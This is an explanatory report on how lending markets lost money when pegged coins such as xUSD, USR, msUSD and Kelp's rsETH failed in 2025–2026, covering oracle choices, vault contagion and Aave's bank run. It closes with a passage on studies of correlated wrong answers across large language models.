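In October 2025, Binance valued the stablecoin USDe too low and liquidated traders whose collateral was sound. Over the next eight months, some lending markets made the opposite mistake. They kept valuing three other dollar coins, xUSD, USR and msUSD, or tokens tied to them, at about the old price while the coins lost most of their value. Li and Xu put the combined losses at about $384 million, including about $255 million lost by lenders who had never held the coins.

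### Borrowing 90 cents against a 50-cent coin

Suppose a coin meant to be worth $1 trades at $0.50, but a lending market with a fixed-price oracle still values it at $1 and lends up to 90% of that. Someone can buy a coin for $0.50, pledge it, borrow $0.90 in USDC and never repay. They make $0.40, and the lenders are left with a $0.50 coin in place of $0.90. Li and Xu call this trade oracle arbitrage. If *p* is the price at which the lenders can eventually sell the coin, *P* is the oracle's price and λ is the share of it that the market lends, then:

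loss per dollar lent = 1 − *p* ÷ (λ × *P*) = 1 − 0.50 ÷ (0.90 × 1.00) = 44%

If the coin later drops to $0.20, the lenders lose 78%. The trader's profit is still $0.40, so nobody gains from the extra loss.

The trade can be repeated until the market runs out of cash or reaches its supply cap. A market with $10 million in cash and a cap of 20 million coins could lend $18 million under the cap, so the cash runs out first. If the coin's final price is $0.50, the market's lenders lose $4.4 million. People who borrowed before the fall can also leave their loans unpaid, since someone who owes $0.80 against each coin has no reason to repay once the coin is worth $0.50. Liquidators don't close these loans because the contract still treats them as safe.

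The trade isn't profitable while the coin is worth more than the market will lend against it. In January 2025, USD0++ fell to $0.909 when its issuer cut the price for early redemption, just below the highest liquidation threshold of $0.915. That left a margin of 0.66%, which trading costs wiped out on any purchase above about $1.33 million. Borrowers took out and abandoned only about $3,000 in loans, and lenders lost $394. But frightened lenders withdrew $401.8 million, the largest such withdrawal among the five events that Li and Xu reconstructed in detail.

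### From an empty market to other vaults

Zbandut and Goldstein point out in *Vault as a credit instrument* (2026) that lenders trapped in an emptied market have no outside source of emergency cash, and that they all see nearly the same information when a run starts.

High interest rates are supposed to bring cash back by pushing borrowers to repay. Morpho, a lending protocol that keeps each market separate, raises a market's rate for as long as it has no cash left. From the formula's initial setting, the rate starts at 16% a year, doubles about every five days and reaches a cap of 800% after 29 days. Debt grows by 17% in that time and then doubles every 32 days. The growing debt hurts borrowers who meant to repay but has no effect on those who never did. After 53 days, a borrower whose collateral was worth twice the original loan would do better to give up the collateral than to repay.

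Vaults spread the shortage to other markets. Suppose a vault has $100 million of deposits, has lost $20 million in the damaged market and can raise $30 million in cash from its other markets. Shared equally, the loss would be 20%, but the first depositors to leave can withdraw the $30 million without taking any loss. The remaining $70 million of deposits then bears the full $20 million, a loss of about 29%. Each depositor therefore does better by leaving early, even if the vault's total loss is modest.

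These withdrawals can drain the available cash from the vault's sound markets and raise interest rates there too. Other vaults that lend to those markets then can't withdraw part of their money. The effect weakens at each step, because a vault usually has only part of its money in the next market and spare cash absorbs some of the withdrawals. Only the freeze spreads, not the original bad debt, so a market with good collateral recovers as its borrowers repay. The exception is a market whose collateral is another pegged coin, because borrowers rushing to repay may sell enough of that coin to break its peg as well.

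Depositors may also leave vaults that have no money in any affected market. If one manager runs two vaults and one is in trouble, depositors in the other cannot easily confirm that their money is safe. Their withdrawals can empty the markets that the second vault lends to.

### Interest that nobody will pay

The debt in an empty market's accounts soon overstates the loss. In the example above, the trader borrowed $0.90 against a $0.50 coin, and the lenders lost $0.40. Once interest has doubled the debt to $1.80, the accounts show a gap of $1.30, but no more money has left the market. Li and Xu call the extra 90 cents phantom interest.

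The abandoned xUSD loans that were traced account by account totaled $67.9 million when borrowers took them out. With interest, they stood at $1.12 billion on the books by 10 September 2026. Phantom interest across xUSD, USR and msUSD was $1.21 billion, more than three times the estimated losses from the three coins combined.

Lenders have one way out of an empty market, which is to use their own claims to repay an abandoned loan and take the collateral at the oracle's price. In the example, if every lender reasons perfectly, they all do this when the growing debt reaches the collateral's value at that price, and each gets about 56 cents per dollar lent. Anyone who acts later may find the collateral gone. Small lenders are probably the least likely to know this option exists.

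### Fifteen events in three years

Li and Xu looked for such cases among 347 pegged coins that had each been worth more than $10 million in total. Between August 2023 and August 2026, 34 of them depegged, which the study defines as trading at least 3% below the intended value for six hours. Li and Xu also checked eight lending protocols for markets that valued a coin at least 8% above its market price for a day and showed signs of stress, such as a long shortage of cash. They found 15 events. Losses totaled $686.8 million, of which lenders bore 66%, holders 27%, borrowers 5% and liquidity providers on exchanges 2%.

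| Losses in $ million | Lenders | Holders | Borrowers | Liquidity providers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xUSD, November 2025 | 229.6 | 25.6 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 256.4 |
| USR, March 2026 | 8.9 | 58.2 | 21.1 | 0.3 | 88.5 |
| msUSD, June 2026 | 17.5 | 18.4 | 2.9 | 0.8 | 39.5 |
| All 15 events | 451.6 | 188.7 | 33.5 | 13.1 | 686.8 |

(The lenders' column includes small losses by people who had lent the failed coin itself.)

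Two events account for 94% of the lenders' losses: the failure of xUSD and the April 2026 failure of Kelp's rsETH, a token pegged to ether. In the other 13 events, lenders bore about 11% of the losses. Li and Xu selected these events because lending markets had overvalued the coin, so the 66% figure does not apply to depegs in general. About $69 million of the total is an upper estimate for the ten events that they did not reconstruct loan by loan.

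### xUSD: the issuer borrowed against its own coin

Stream Finance, which issued xUSD, disclosed on 4 November 2025 that an outside fund manager had lost $93 million. Lending markets had valued xUSD at up to about $1.27 because the token was supposed to gain value as Stream's investments earned money. xUSD fell to as little as six cents.

According to Tiger Research, a commentator known as CBB publicly warned on 29 October that xUSD had $170 million of collateral visible on blockchains and $530 million of borrowing. Stream had pledged its own coin to borrow from lending protocols, which Tiger Research compares to taking out a bank loan against an IOU you wrote yourself. Around the same time, a hack of the exchange Balancer frightened users into withdrawing from Stream. Zbandut and Goldstein's earlier paper, *Institutionalizing risk curation in decentralized credit* (2025), explains that this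 kind of repeated borrowing raises returns in calm periods but speeds up liquidations under stress.

Lenders lost $229 million on xUSD, mostly on loans made while the coin still seemed sound, so oracle arbitrage cannot explain most of the losses. Li and Xu found that borrowers took out virtually all the recent loans before xUSD lost its peg, and that borrowing peaked almost 11 days before the peg broke. One address linked to Stream borrowed $32 million on the Plume blockchain against newly created xUSD. Most of the other losses came from older loans on the lending protocols Euler and Silo, including loans from a large vault on the Plasma blockchain.

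The fixed price prevented liquidations once the coin fell, but an accurate price probably wouldn't have saved most of the money. Only about 1% of all xUSD was in exchange pools when it depegged, compared with 16% in lending markets, so liquidators would have struggled to sell what they seized.

The failure spread to coins that held claims on Stream. Elixir, the issuer of the stablecoin deUSD, had lent Stream $68 million, about 65% of deUSD's backing, through private vaults on Morpho. deUSD fell 98%, to $0.015, according to BlockEden.xyz (2025). USDX, a $600 million coin from another issuer, dropped to $0.34 in the same period, but Chaos Labs' *DeFi's Contagion Loop* traces a likely shortfall in USDX's reserves to the market crash of 10 October. The panic over Stream may only have exposed the shortfall by leading holders to ask for their money back.

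### How much lending was exposed to Stream?

Wen and Chen's *Contagion through opacity* (2026), another study of the November collapses, found that public lending markets had negligible exposure to the failed coins. Li and Xu report that Wen and Chen measured this exposure at $7.6 million, about a thirtieth of the lenders' losses on xUSD in Li and Xu's own study.

The two results are compatible because the studies counted different loans. Wen and Chen counted stablecoin borrowing in Morpho and Euler markets that accepted the failed tokens directly as collateral. Only one market qualified, and it lent against a staked version of deUSD. Li and Xu checked the same market and found $8.65 million; interest accounts for the difference. They then added other lending protocols, tokens derived from xUSD and markets on seven blockchains, including Plume and Plasma, where most of the losses occurred.

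The broader count is the better measure of who lost money, since a lender on Plasma lost as much as one on Ethereum would have. But neither figure measures how far the failure spread among unconnected parties. The $32 million loan on Plume went to an address linked to Stream, and Elixir lent to Stream directly, so both losses came from lending to the failing business itself. BlockEden's widely quoted figure of $285 million is an estimate of connected debt across blockchains, some of which lenders might still have recovered.

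### USR: an automatic tool supplied the cash

Unlike xUSD, USR failed because of an attack. At about 02:21 UTC on 22 March 2026, an attacker used a compromised key to create about 80 million unbacked USR. A single account controlled minting, and the contract set no limit on the number of coins, according to The Block's *Resolv's USR stablecoin depegs after attacker mints 80 million unbacked tokens*. The attacker sold most of the coins and extracted roughly $25 million. Resolv, the issuer, said the reserves behind the original coins were intact.

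This time oracle arbitrage worked much as Li and Xu's model predicts. By 02:35, the price of USR had fallen below the amount that some markets would lend against it. Traders bought the cheap coins, pledged them at full value and borrowed $9.07 million. All of the recorded borrowing came after the price had fallen that far, and lenders lost almost all of the money.

The affected markets had only $590,000 available to lend a day earlier, and 93% of that borrowed cash arrived during the event. Morpho's Public Allocator tool lets anyone move a vault's idle money into a market that needs cash, within limits set by the vault's manager. In normal times this helps borrowers and earns interest for depositors. During the attack, a trader could use it to refill an overvalued market and borrow the new money in the same transaction. Protos' *Main Street’s msUSD collapses as Altura winds down vault* reports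 that some managers let the tool continue to fund these markets. Each step followed the rules, so a check for invalid transactions would not have stopped the attack.

USR was also hard to track because it had several derivatives. Li and Xu found 271 affected markets on six blockchains, and almost half of them listed a related token instead of USR. One such token was RLP, a second token from Resolv. In the worst-affected RLP market, nearly all the money stayed out on loan for more than four months.

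Holders bore the largest loss, which the study puts at $58.2 million. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers valued every coin at $0.50. Resolv agreed to pay $1 for coins held before the attack and $0.50 for coins bought afterwards, but the researchers could not separate the two groups.

### msUSD: a run on a coin with unverified reserves

Main Street Finance, the issuer of msUSD, said it earned about 12% a year from box spreads, which are combinations of options designed to pay a fixed sum on a set date. Selling them early can be expensive. Popa (2026), in *msUSD*, reports that the company paid redemptions in full on a first-come, first-served basis, but had only around $4 million of USDC ready for about 74 million coins. Its insurance fund held msUSD, so the fund would lose value in the crisis it was supposed to cover.

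On 20 June 2026, msUSD collapsed amid a dispute between its issuer, Main Street, and Accountable, the firm that verified its reserves. Accountable ended the contract because Main Street had not met its standards. The price fell to about six cents the next day and had recovered only to about 28 cents by early July. Main Street said the coin was fully backed, but nobody outside the company could tell at that time whether money was missing or merely tied up.

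Some holders and lenders took their money out before msUSD collapsed, and these warnings did not show in its price. Two wallets redeemed about $8 million at full price in the five days before the collapse, according to Webacy's *The msUSD Depeg* (2026), though Popa notes that no evidence ties them to company insiders. Lenders had also withdrawn $7.27 million from the main lending market, which ran out of cash 70 hours before the coin lost its peg.

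The collateral in that market was msY, a token representing a share in Main Street's investments. Two Morpho markets lent up to 86% and 91.5% of its value, and both used the same price feed, which reported the issuer's book value of $1.064 instead of a market price. The feed last updated at 11:49 UTC on 20 June, and every later request for a price failed, so nobody could liquidate a loan in either market even when msY was trading at around 10 cents. Even a working feed of market prices might not have protected the lenders. Popa cites an estimate that selling $1 million of msY would have raised only about $354,000, while borrowers in the larger market owed more than $20 million.

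Nearly all the money in that market, about $18 million, came from one vault managed by AlphaPing. By 9 July, the debt had grown on paper to $25.6 million against $9.1 million of collateral, but Morpho's data still showed no bad debt. The interest rate had reached about 298,000% a year, which is the 800% cap with continuous compounding.

Popa argues that the design of msUSD mattered more than the loss of its verifier. Main Street's documents described a way to share losses equally among people redeeming coins, but the company had not automated it. Its administrators could have made a similar cut to payouts by hand, but there is no sign that they did before the cash ran out. Much of this account of the design comes from a single due-diligence report, which its author later retracted. But the small cash reserve and the frozen feed are enough to explain why holders rushed to leave and why lenders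 were trapped.

### Withdrawals from AlphaPing's other vaults

AlphaPing's vault had also lent against AVLT, a token issued by Altura, another investment business. The vault withdrew its money from the AVLT market to pay depositors who were leaving because of msUSD, and that market ran out of cash within 48 hours. Li and Xu had modeled this kind of contagion through a shared vault.

Another market funded by AlphaPing lent against a token called AZND and had no connection to msUSD. It also ran out of cash within 48 hours, while a comparison market always had at least 10% of its deposits available. Together, AlphaPing's vaults lost 65% of their deposits within ten days, although only one was exposed to msUSD.

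Altura also suffered a run. It told depositors that it had never had exposure to Main Street and had already paid out more than $5 million in a day. According to Protos, redemptions had reached $8.5 million twelve hours later, and Altura announced that it would close the vault. It later paused withdrawals because some of its investments would take longer to sell. AVLT dropped from $1.09 to $0.93 within a day, and later fell below $0.60.

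It is hard to say which link brought the run to Altura. AlphaPing had more than $10 million of exposure to AVLT, so its link to Altura was financial as well as reputational. Altura also used Accountable to verify its reserves, according to The Block's *Altura winds down stablecoin vault after 'unprecedented level' of withdrawal requests* (2026). Like Main Street, it promised quick withdrawals while investing in assets that were slow to sell. The AZND market is better evidence that a shared manager can be enough to start a run, although it is only one market and its depositors may have had other reasons to leave.

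### Which price should a lending market use?

A fixed price and a market price protect different people, and the better choice depends on why the coin has fallen:

| Why the coin falls | Fixed price | Market price |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary panic | Lenders may have to wait, but recover when the coin does | Borrowers lose collateral that would have recovered |
| Loss of the backing | Lenders bear losses on abandoned loans | Borrowers lose first, and lenders lose if liquidators cannot sell in time |
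| Creation of unbacked coins | Lenders lose what traders borrow against them | Lenders can still lose if an attacker pledges the coins before the price falls |

The USDC panic of March 2023 showed the drawback of using a market price, but the stablecoin apxUSD shows the benefit. It fell to as little as $0.75 in June 2026, and liquidations in one group of Morpho markets exceeded $4 million on 5 June. Lenders there had no bad debt, according to Steakhouse Financial's *DeFi Markets Update 2026-06-10* (2026). Steakhouse manages vaults and has an interest in presenting them as safe, but Li and Xu also put lending losses from apxUSD at only about $50,000 across the protocols they studied.

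In the first hours of a depeg, lenders often cannot know whether the coin will recover. The better default is a price that follows the market, at least for coins that trade enough for liquidators to sell them. Even when liquidations fail, a market price stops people from buying the coin cheaply and borrowing more against it than they paid. This limits the loss to money already lent, whereas under a fixed price traders can take the idle cash too. For a thinly traded token like msY, neither type of price offers much protection, and a low supply cap is safer.

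Seven of the lending protocols in the study still used fixed prices for some pegged collateral in August 2026, partly because these prices cause no harm in normal times. The lenders who bear the risk often lend through a vault and may not know which oracle it uses.

### Estimating the worst case in advance

Blockchains record how much cash each market has, what it accepts as collateral and at what price. Li and Xu use these public figures to calculate the most that a depeg could cost before it happens. Their lending term covers the cash that borrowers could still take out of each market:

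most that can leave a market = the smaller of (cash available) and (λ × *P* × number of coins pledged)

For an attack that creates unbacked coins, the calculation uses the supply cap instead of the number of coins pledged, because the attacker can create as many coins as the market will accept. The cash available includes money that tools such as the Public Allocator could move into the market. The full bound also includes the value of every coin in circulation, possible liquidation penalties, the sound coins in exchange pools, and the result of the same calculation for any other coin that holds the first one in reserve.

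| In $ million | Lending term | Actually borrowed | Full bound | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xUSD | 3.76 | 33.3 | 381.7 | 256.4 |
| USR | 34.6 | 9.07 | 195.9 | 88.5 |
| msUSD | 3.75 | 0.35 | 127.1 | 39.5 |

The lending term failed for xUSD because it covered the markets at only one moment, and lenders deposited another $26.3 million during the event, which borrowers also took. Adding these deposits still leaves $3.2 million unexplained. Li and Xu don't establish why people deposited more, but a market short of cash pays high interest, which may have attracted lenders who did not understand the danger.

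The lending term also leaves out losses on existing loans. Lenders lost $229 million on xUSD, about 60 times the lending term, mostly because of earlier loans. The full bound includes those losses only because it counts the coin's entire value, including coins pledged as collateral, which also makes the bound easy to satisfy. It held in all five events that Li and Xu reconstructed, but for rsETH and USD0++ it was more than ten times the actual loss.

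The method is more useful for checking a single vault. Before the attack on USR, the Gauntlet USDC Frontier vault held $118.9 million, and its limits allowed it to put up to $25 million into markets with a fixed price for USR. A depositor could have calculated that at most 21% of the vault was at risk. It lost 1.4%. Managers can lower the maximum share at risk by reducing the limits, without predicting which coin will fail.

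Li and Xu also calculated the exposure of 137 pegged coins as of 30 August 2026. If USDT fell to half its value, the total loss could reach $52.8 billion, nearly all of it borne by holders. For lenders, the most dangerous coin was wstETH, a form of Lido's staked ether. A fall to half its intended value could cost them $1.05 billion through new borrowing alone. The estimates exclude 56 markets that had already run out of cash, where recorded debt, inflated by phantom interest, was $4.97 billion. Li and Xu also assumed in each estimate that every other coin remains sound, so the estimates are a poor guide to a period like November 2025, when several coins failed within days of each other.

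## Kelp's rsETH, April 2026: unbacked collateral and a run on Aave

On 18 April 2026, an attacker obtained 116,500 rsETH, a token pegged to ether, and pledged most of it on Aave to borrow about $195 million, nearly all in ether. People who had lent ether, rather than holders of rsETH, bore the loss. Lenders withdrew about $8.45 billion in two days, and several of Aave's largest pools had nothing left to pay out.

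Kelp issues rsETH to people who deposit ether or staked ether. The deposits earn income, so one rsETH was worth about 1.07 ether by April. Kelp also offers copies of the token on about 20 other blockchains through a bridge, which locks one rsETH on Ethereum for each copy and releases it when the holder destroys the copy. The bridge acts on messages sent from the other blockchains through a system called LayerZero, and Kelp had set it to accept any message that a single verifier approved. On 18 April, the bridge accepted a forged message and released tokens although nobody had destroyed any copies. Almost half of the applications using LayerZero also relied on one verifier, according to The Defiant's *DeFi Still in Limbo After $290M Kelp DAO Hack*.

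Most of the times below come from Glassnode's *Anatomy of a Liquidity Freeze* (2026) and Aave's *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)*. The time when the supply cap filled comes from Li and Xu.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 April, 17:35 | The bridge releases 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million |
| 17:50 | Aave's main Ethereum market reaches its supply cap for rsETH |
| 18:21 | Kelp pauses its contracts |
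| 18:52 | Aave starts freezing its rsETH markets |
| By 19:00 | Aave's ether pool on Ethereum is almost empty |
| 19 April, 02:00 | The USDT pool is almost empty |
| 02:28 | Aave freezes ether on six markets |
| 05:00 | The USDC pool is almost empty |

### Why ether lenders bore the loss

The attacker's tokens looked like any other rsETH, but a copy of each still existed on another blockchain, so two holders had a claim on the same ether. Even after Kelp recovered some tokens, 112,204 rsETH had no ether backing them, and the remaining ether covered only about 85% of all rsETH.

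Aave's oracle did not reflect the missing backing because it used Kelp's own exchange rate between rsETH and ether, which had not changed. Using a market price would probably not have stopped the first loans, since the attacker pledged the tokens within minutes instead of selling them. In the largest loan, the attacker pledged rsETH worth $131 million, borrowed ether worth $121 million and never repaid it.

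Aave allowed such large loans because the prices of rsETH and ether normally move together. In January it had raised the limit for borrowing ether against rsETH from 72% of the collateral's value to 93%, according to Galaxy Research (2026). LlamaRisk, one of Aave's risk advisers, had supported the change in *Add WETH to the rsETH LST E-Mode on Aave Core Instance*, citing "minimal incremental risk". (WETH is the form of ether that lending contracts hold.) Under the old limit, the attacker's collateral on Ethereum would have supported about $95 million of loans instead of $122 million, so the loss would have been smaller but still large.

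Aave's main market on each blockchain lends ether from one shared pool against any type of collateral its voters have approved, so everyone who had lent ether there was exposed to rsETH. The attacker's loans equaled about 2% of the ether in the main Ethereum pool and 21% of the much smaller pool on Arbitrum, another blockchain.

The eventual loss also depended on Kelp. It could reduce the value of every rsETH by 15.1%, or protect the tokens on Ethereum and reduce the copies elsewhere by 73.5%. Aave estimated how much of each ether pool would be lost:

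| | All rsETH shares the loss | Only the copies lose value |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 1.5% | 0% |
| Arbitrum | 3.1% | 26.7% |
| Base | 3.0% | 23.3% |
| Mantle | 9.5% | 71.5% |
| Bad debt on all blockchains | $123.7 million | $230.1 million |

The attacker had borrowed nothing from Aave on Base or Mantle. Lenders there were at risk because ordinary borrowers had pledged copies of rsETH.

Lenders lose less in total when everyone shares the loss, because more borrowers' margins absorb part of it first. Suppose a borrower owes $93 against $100 of rsETH, a margin of $7. A 15.1% reduction leaves $84.90 of collateral and a loss of $8.10 for lenders, while a 73.5% reduction leaves $26.50 and a loss of $66.50.

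### Shared pools and isolated markets

On the same day, only two of Morpho's isolated markets were exposed to rsETH, for about $1 million in total. This is good evidence that isolation protects lenders who have avoided a particular collateral. Several people on Aave's forum took it as proof that isolated markets are safer, but Morpho's exposure was small partly because its lenders had put little money into those two markets. In 2025, lenders lost $229 million on Stream's xUSD, much of it in isolated markets.

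Isolated markets confine a loss to fewer lenders than a shared pool does, but each of those lenders loses more. Suppose people have lent $1 billion of ether, including $50 million against a token that becomes worthless. In a shared pool, everyone loses 5%. In isolated markets, the lenders behind the $50 million lose everything and the others lose nothing. The others also have less reason to run, as long as they can tell which market holds their money, though vault depositors may not know this.

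The choice of collateral matters at least as much as the structure of the pool. SparkLend also uses a shared pool, but Glassnode reports that it had stopped accepting rsETH as collateral in January and was unaffected. (Li and Xu do list it among the places where the attacker pledged tokens.)

### How the run spread to stablecoins

At 17:00 UTC on 18 April, lenders could withdraw $689 million of ether from Aave's main Ethereum pool, and the rest was on loan. Two hours later, only $1.5 million was left. The attacker borrowed about $122 million from this pool, so other users took most of the money. The crypto entrepreneur Justin Sun withdrew 65,584 ether from Aave that day, worth about $150 million.

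Lenders who were too late to withdraw their ether could still borrow stablecoins against it. Someone with $100,000 of ether in the pool could borrow a maximum of $80,500 in USDT and take it out of Aave. Having borrowed that much, they could repay the loan and get their ether back if the pool recovered, and would lose at most $19,500 if it did not. Lenders borrowed about $300 million this way, according to a CoinDesk estimate cited by Glassnode. These loans and ordinary withdrawals emptied the USDT and USDC pools overnight. About $5.1 billion of stablecoin deposits were then hard to withdraw, although the attacker had mainly borrowed ether.

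The ether pool was still fully lent out on 21 April, three days after the attack. The USDT, USDC and DAI pools were also fully lent out within hours and stayed that way for days, according to Delphi Digital. Bloomberg Law's *DeFi Rescue Hurts Anti-Wall Street Pitch After $10 Billion Run* (2026) reported that Aave's founder and his allies were still trying to make withdrawals possible on 27 April. A participant in the *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* discussion complained that people with bots could claim each repayment before ordinary lenders could.

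Galaxy Research's $8.45 billion figure covers the first two days. *Aave Hit by $15B Outflows* (Oramas, 2026) reports that deposits fell by $15.1 billion in three and a half days. The figures differ partly because the lower one subtracts loans from deposits. If a borrower repays $90 of ether and withdraws $100 of staked ether, total deposits fall by $100, but deposits minus loans fall by only $10.

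The run was large compared with the likely loss. Receipts for ether deposits on Aave traded at a discount of only 1–2%, close to the 1.5% loss that Aave estimated for Ethereum if the loss were spread across all rsETH. Lenders on Ethereum who could wait had little to gain by withdrawing. But on the first evening nobody knew how Kelp would divide the loss or how long withdrawals would take, and lenders on Arbitrum could lose much more.

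People also withdrew from lending protocols with little or no exposure to rsETH, including Morpho. The total value held in DeFi fell by about $13 billion in 48 hours. Several other tokens based on staked ether kept their normal price against ether, so people seem to have been worried about lending protocols rather than staked ether in general.

The empty pool also weakened liquidations, because Aave could pay liquidators only in receipts for ether that nobody could withdraw. The receipts traded 1–2% below full value, so liquidators could still profit from their 5% bonus, but a larger discount could have eliminated that profit. Aave estimated that a 20% fall in ether's price would make $53 million of loans on Ethereum unsafe, and a 50% fall would make $940 million unsafe. A sharp fall during those days could have caused a second round of bad debt.

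### What each circuit breaker did

The supply cap took effect first, 15 minutes after the theft, without anyone's approval. Li and Xu credit it with stopping further borrowing within minutes. But the cap was 530,000 rsETH, worth about $1.3 billion, so the attacker could deposit 53,400 tokens before reaching it. It also covered only Aave's Ethereum market, and the attacker pledged another 36,167 rsETH on Aave's Arbitrum market and about 17,400 on Compound. If the attacker went there because the Ethereum market was full, the cap moved some of the loss to other lenders instead of preventing it. A much lower cap on every market would have prevented more of the loss.

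Kelp's pause, 46 minutes after the theft, blocked two further releases of about 40,000 rsETH each, together worth roughly $200 million. It was the most valuable early human intervention because it kept more unbacked tokens from reaching any lending protocol.

Aave took 77 minutes to freeze rsETH, and the freeze needed approval from five of nine keyholders. By then the attacker had finished borrowing. The freeze stopped anyone else from pledging rsETH of uncertain value, but it did not slow withdrawals from the ether pool. SparkLend, Fluid and Upshift froze their rsETH markets within hours.

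Users replying to Aave's first public notice, *rsETH incident* (2026), suggested limiting how much people could borrow in a given time. For example, a limit of 500 ether a minute across all of Aave would have capped borrowing before the freeze at 38,500 ether, less than half of what the attacker took. It would also have delayed honest borrowers who needed large loans.

Aave's freeze of ether at 02:28 on 19 April probably did more harm than good. (Aave's report dates the freeze to 20 April, but Aave announced it on the forum before a 19 April reply by Pablo (2026, *rsETH incident*).) The freeze was meant to stop people from borrowing stablecoins against ether, but almost no USDT was left by then. It also blocked new deposits of ether, the main source of cash for lenders who wanted to withdraw. On 21 April, Aave reopened the main Ethereum pool to deposits but still blocked loans against them.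 Those settings would have been better from the start, although few people may have wanted to deposit during the run.

On 19 April Aave also cut the highest rate for borrowing ether on four smaller markets from 8.5–10.5% to 3%, and it made a similar cut on Ethereum the next day. The cuts protected borrowers who had used the ether to buy staked ether, since high rates could have made their loans unprofitable. But lower rates also gave borrowers less reason to repay, which hurt lenders waiting to withdraw.

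A waiting period worked better for Aave's insurance fund, Umbrella. Its members had committed about $54 million of ether to cover losses in the main Ethereum market, but not on Arbitrum or the other blockchains. By 20 April, the owners of 80% of that ether had asked to withdraw it. They had to wait 20 days, which kept the money available while Aave worked on a rescue.

Arbitrum's Security Council recovered some of the stolen money. On the evening of 20 April, New York time, nine of its 12 members approved an emergency change to move 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, out of the attacker's control. The attacker immediately began moving other funds. The council could use the same power against any account, so users depend heavily on its judgment. People with court judgments against North Korea, which investigators suspected of the attack, later claimed the frozen ether, according to The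 Block's *Aave liquidates Kelp DAO attacker's remaining rsETH positions* (2026).

On 6 May, Aave's voters lowered the oracle's price for rsETH so that they could liquidate the attacker's loans, which still counted as safe at the normal price. A general price cut in April would have been dangerous, because 17 loans on Ethereum with $818 million of debt were within 5% of liquidation. In May, Aave instead used instructions written for the attacker's loans and planned to restore the price afterwards. The seizure secured 89,567 rsETH but came 18 days too late to affect the run.

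### The rescue fund and the deficit that remained

Aave and other crypto organizations formed a coalition, DeFi United, to repair the damage. In late April, TokenLogic (2026), in *[ARFC] rsETH Incident Funding Update*, calculated that the copies of rsETH on other blockchains represented claims on 163,183 ether. Kelp had recovered tokens worth 43,168 ether, which left a gap of about 120,000. The ether frozen on Arbitrum and the attacker's surplus collateral could reduce the gap to about 75,000, but only after several weeks.

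The coalition therefore needed more money at first than it expected to lose. It had pledges of $303 million, or 132,650 ether, according to Sentora's *Ecosystem Stress Test*. These included donations, a credit line of up to 30,000 ether from Mantle and a proposed 25,000 ether from Aave's treasury. Some Aave voters objected to paying before Aave had tightened its collateral rules. One critic argued that Aave had covered a smaller loss in 2022 without reforming and was about to repeat the mistake. Others answered that trapped lenders needed help immediately and that new rules could follow.

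The bridge lacked 112,204 rsETH, and Aave's pools lacked the ether that the attacker had borrowed. Each seized rsETH token could help fill either gap, but not both. Unchained reported that under the April plan, the coalition would use the pledged ether to buy rsETH for the bridge, then redeem the seized tokens and use the proceeds to clear the remaining deficit.

Li and Xu found that the seized tokens had gone to the bridge or been destroyed instead. This restored the backing of rsETH, so its holders had no lasting loss, but it returned no ether to Aave's pools and did not repay the people who had lent against rsETH. Despite the large rescue fund, the pools still had a deficit of 82,800 ether and 821 wstETH, valued at $195.3 million, on 10 September 2026.

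The pledged money could still have covered the deficit. LlamaRisk's *[Direct-to-AIP] WETH Unfreeze and LTV Restoration Across Aave V3 Instances* (2026), written in May, recommended reopening the ether markets only if the coalition covered the deficit. Li and Xu's figures show that the deficit had not been covered on the pools' books by September, but not whether the coalition had set money aside for it.

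According to AMBCrypto, the share of ether on loan had fallen from 99–100% by the time Kelp and Aave were refilling the bridge, so lenders could withdraw again despite the deficit. If the deficit is never covered, the last lenders to withdraw will bear it, unless Aave first writes it down and divides the loss.

### The November proposal to freeze riskier collateral

On 10 November 2026, LlamaRisk proposed that Aave's main Ethereum market stop accepting new deposits of several tokens and new loans against them. The three largest were osETH and rETH, both forms of staked ether, and LBTC, a bitcoin token. Together they made up $538.6 million of collateral backing $364.1 million of debt, according to EconoTimes' *LlamaRisk Proposes Aave Freezes Affecting $538.6 Million in Collateral* (2026). Basis Desk's *Aave V3 Core Proposes Freezing $1.33B in Long-Tail Collateral* (2026) gives a larger total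 that appears to include rsETH and another bitcoin token, both of which Aave had already frozen.

The issuers of the two staked-ether tokens objected to being grouped in one package. In a forum post signed by its founder, StakeWise, which issues osETH, asked for a separate vote. Rocket Pool asked for a separate review of rETH, according to EconoTimes' *Rocket Pool Seeks a Separate Aave Risk Review for rETH Token* (2026). Rocket Pool had a reasonable case on loan size, since debt against rETH was only 43% of the collateral's value, compared with 92% for osETH.

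A formal vote had not begun by 11 November. Even if the proposal passed, existing loans would stay open, including $256.6 million of ether borrowed against osETH. Lenders would remain exposed to a failure of osETH until those borrowers repaid.

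## Do language models make the same mistakes? Error studies and simulated markets

In April 2026, people who had lent ether on Aave could not withdraw it because a shared pool linked them to a token they had never bought. AI agents can fail together without such a link if the models behind them make the same mistakes. A company that uses one model to check another is relying on them to get different questions wrong. Researchers have tested this assumption by giving many large language models, the systems behind chatbots and most AI agents, the same questions and comparing their errors.

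### How often models give the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models, mainly on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face and HELM. For each pair of models, they looked only at questions that both had answered wrongly. Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so overall agreement is a poor measure of shared mistakes.

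On Helm, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random guesses would have matched a third of the time. Most Hugging Face questions had ten options, which made chance matches rarer. The researchers then estimated which features of a pair went with more agreement:

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
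| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Expected from random guesses | 13% | 33% |
| Increase if both models come from one company | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Increase if both have the same base architecture | 7.6 points | no data |
| Increase if both are well above average in accuracy | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

("Well above average" here means one standard deviation, a common measure of spread.)

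Some pairs of models made almost identical mistakes. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection between them. Buyers therefore cannot always tell from the companies' names whether two models are different.

Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Many people who don't know the capital of Australia say Sydney, without having copied one another. Suppose one of three wrong options attracts 70% of those who err and the other two attract 15% each. Two people who err independently would then agree about 54% of the time, not far below the 60% on Helm. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the questions rather than from anything the models share. The cause matters little to someone who wants a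 second model to catch the first one's mistakes, since both still give the same wrong answer.

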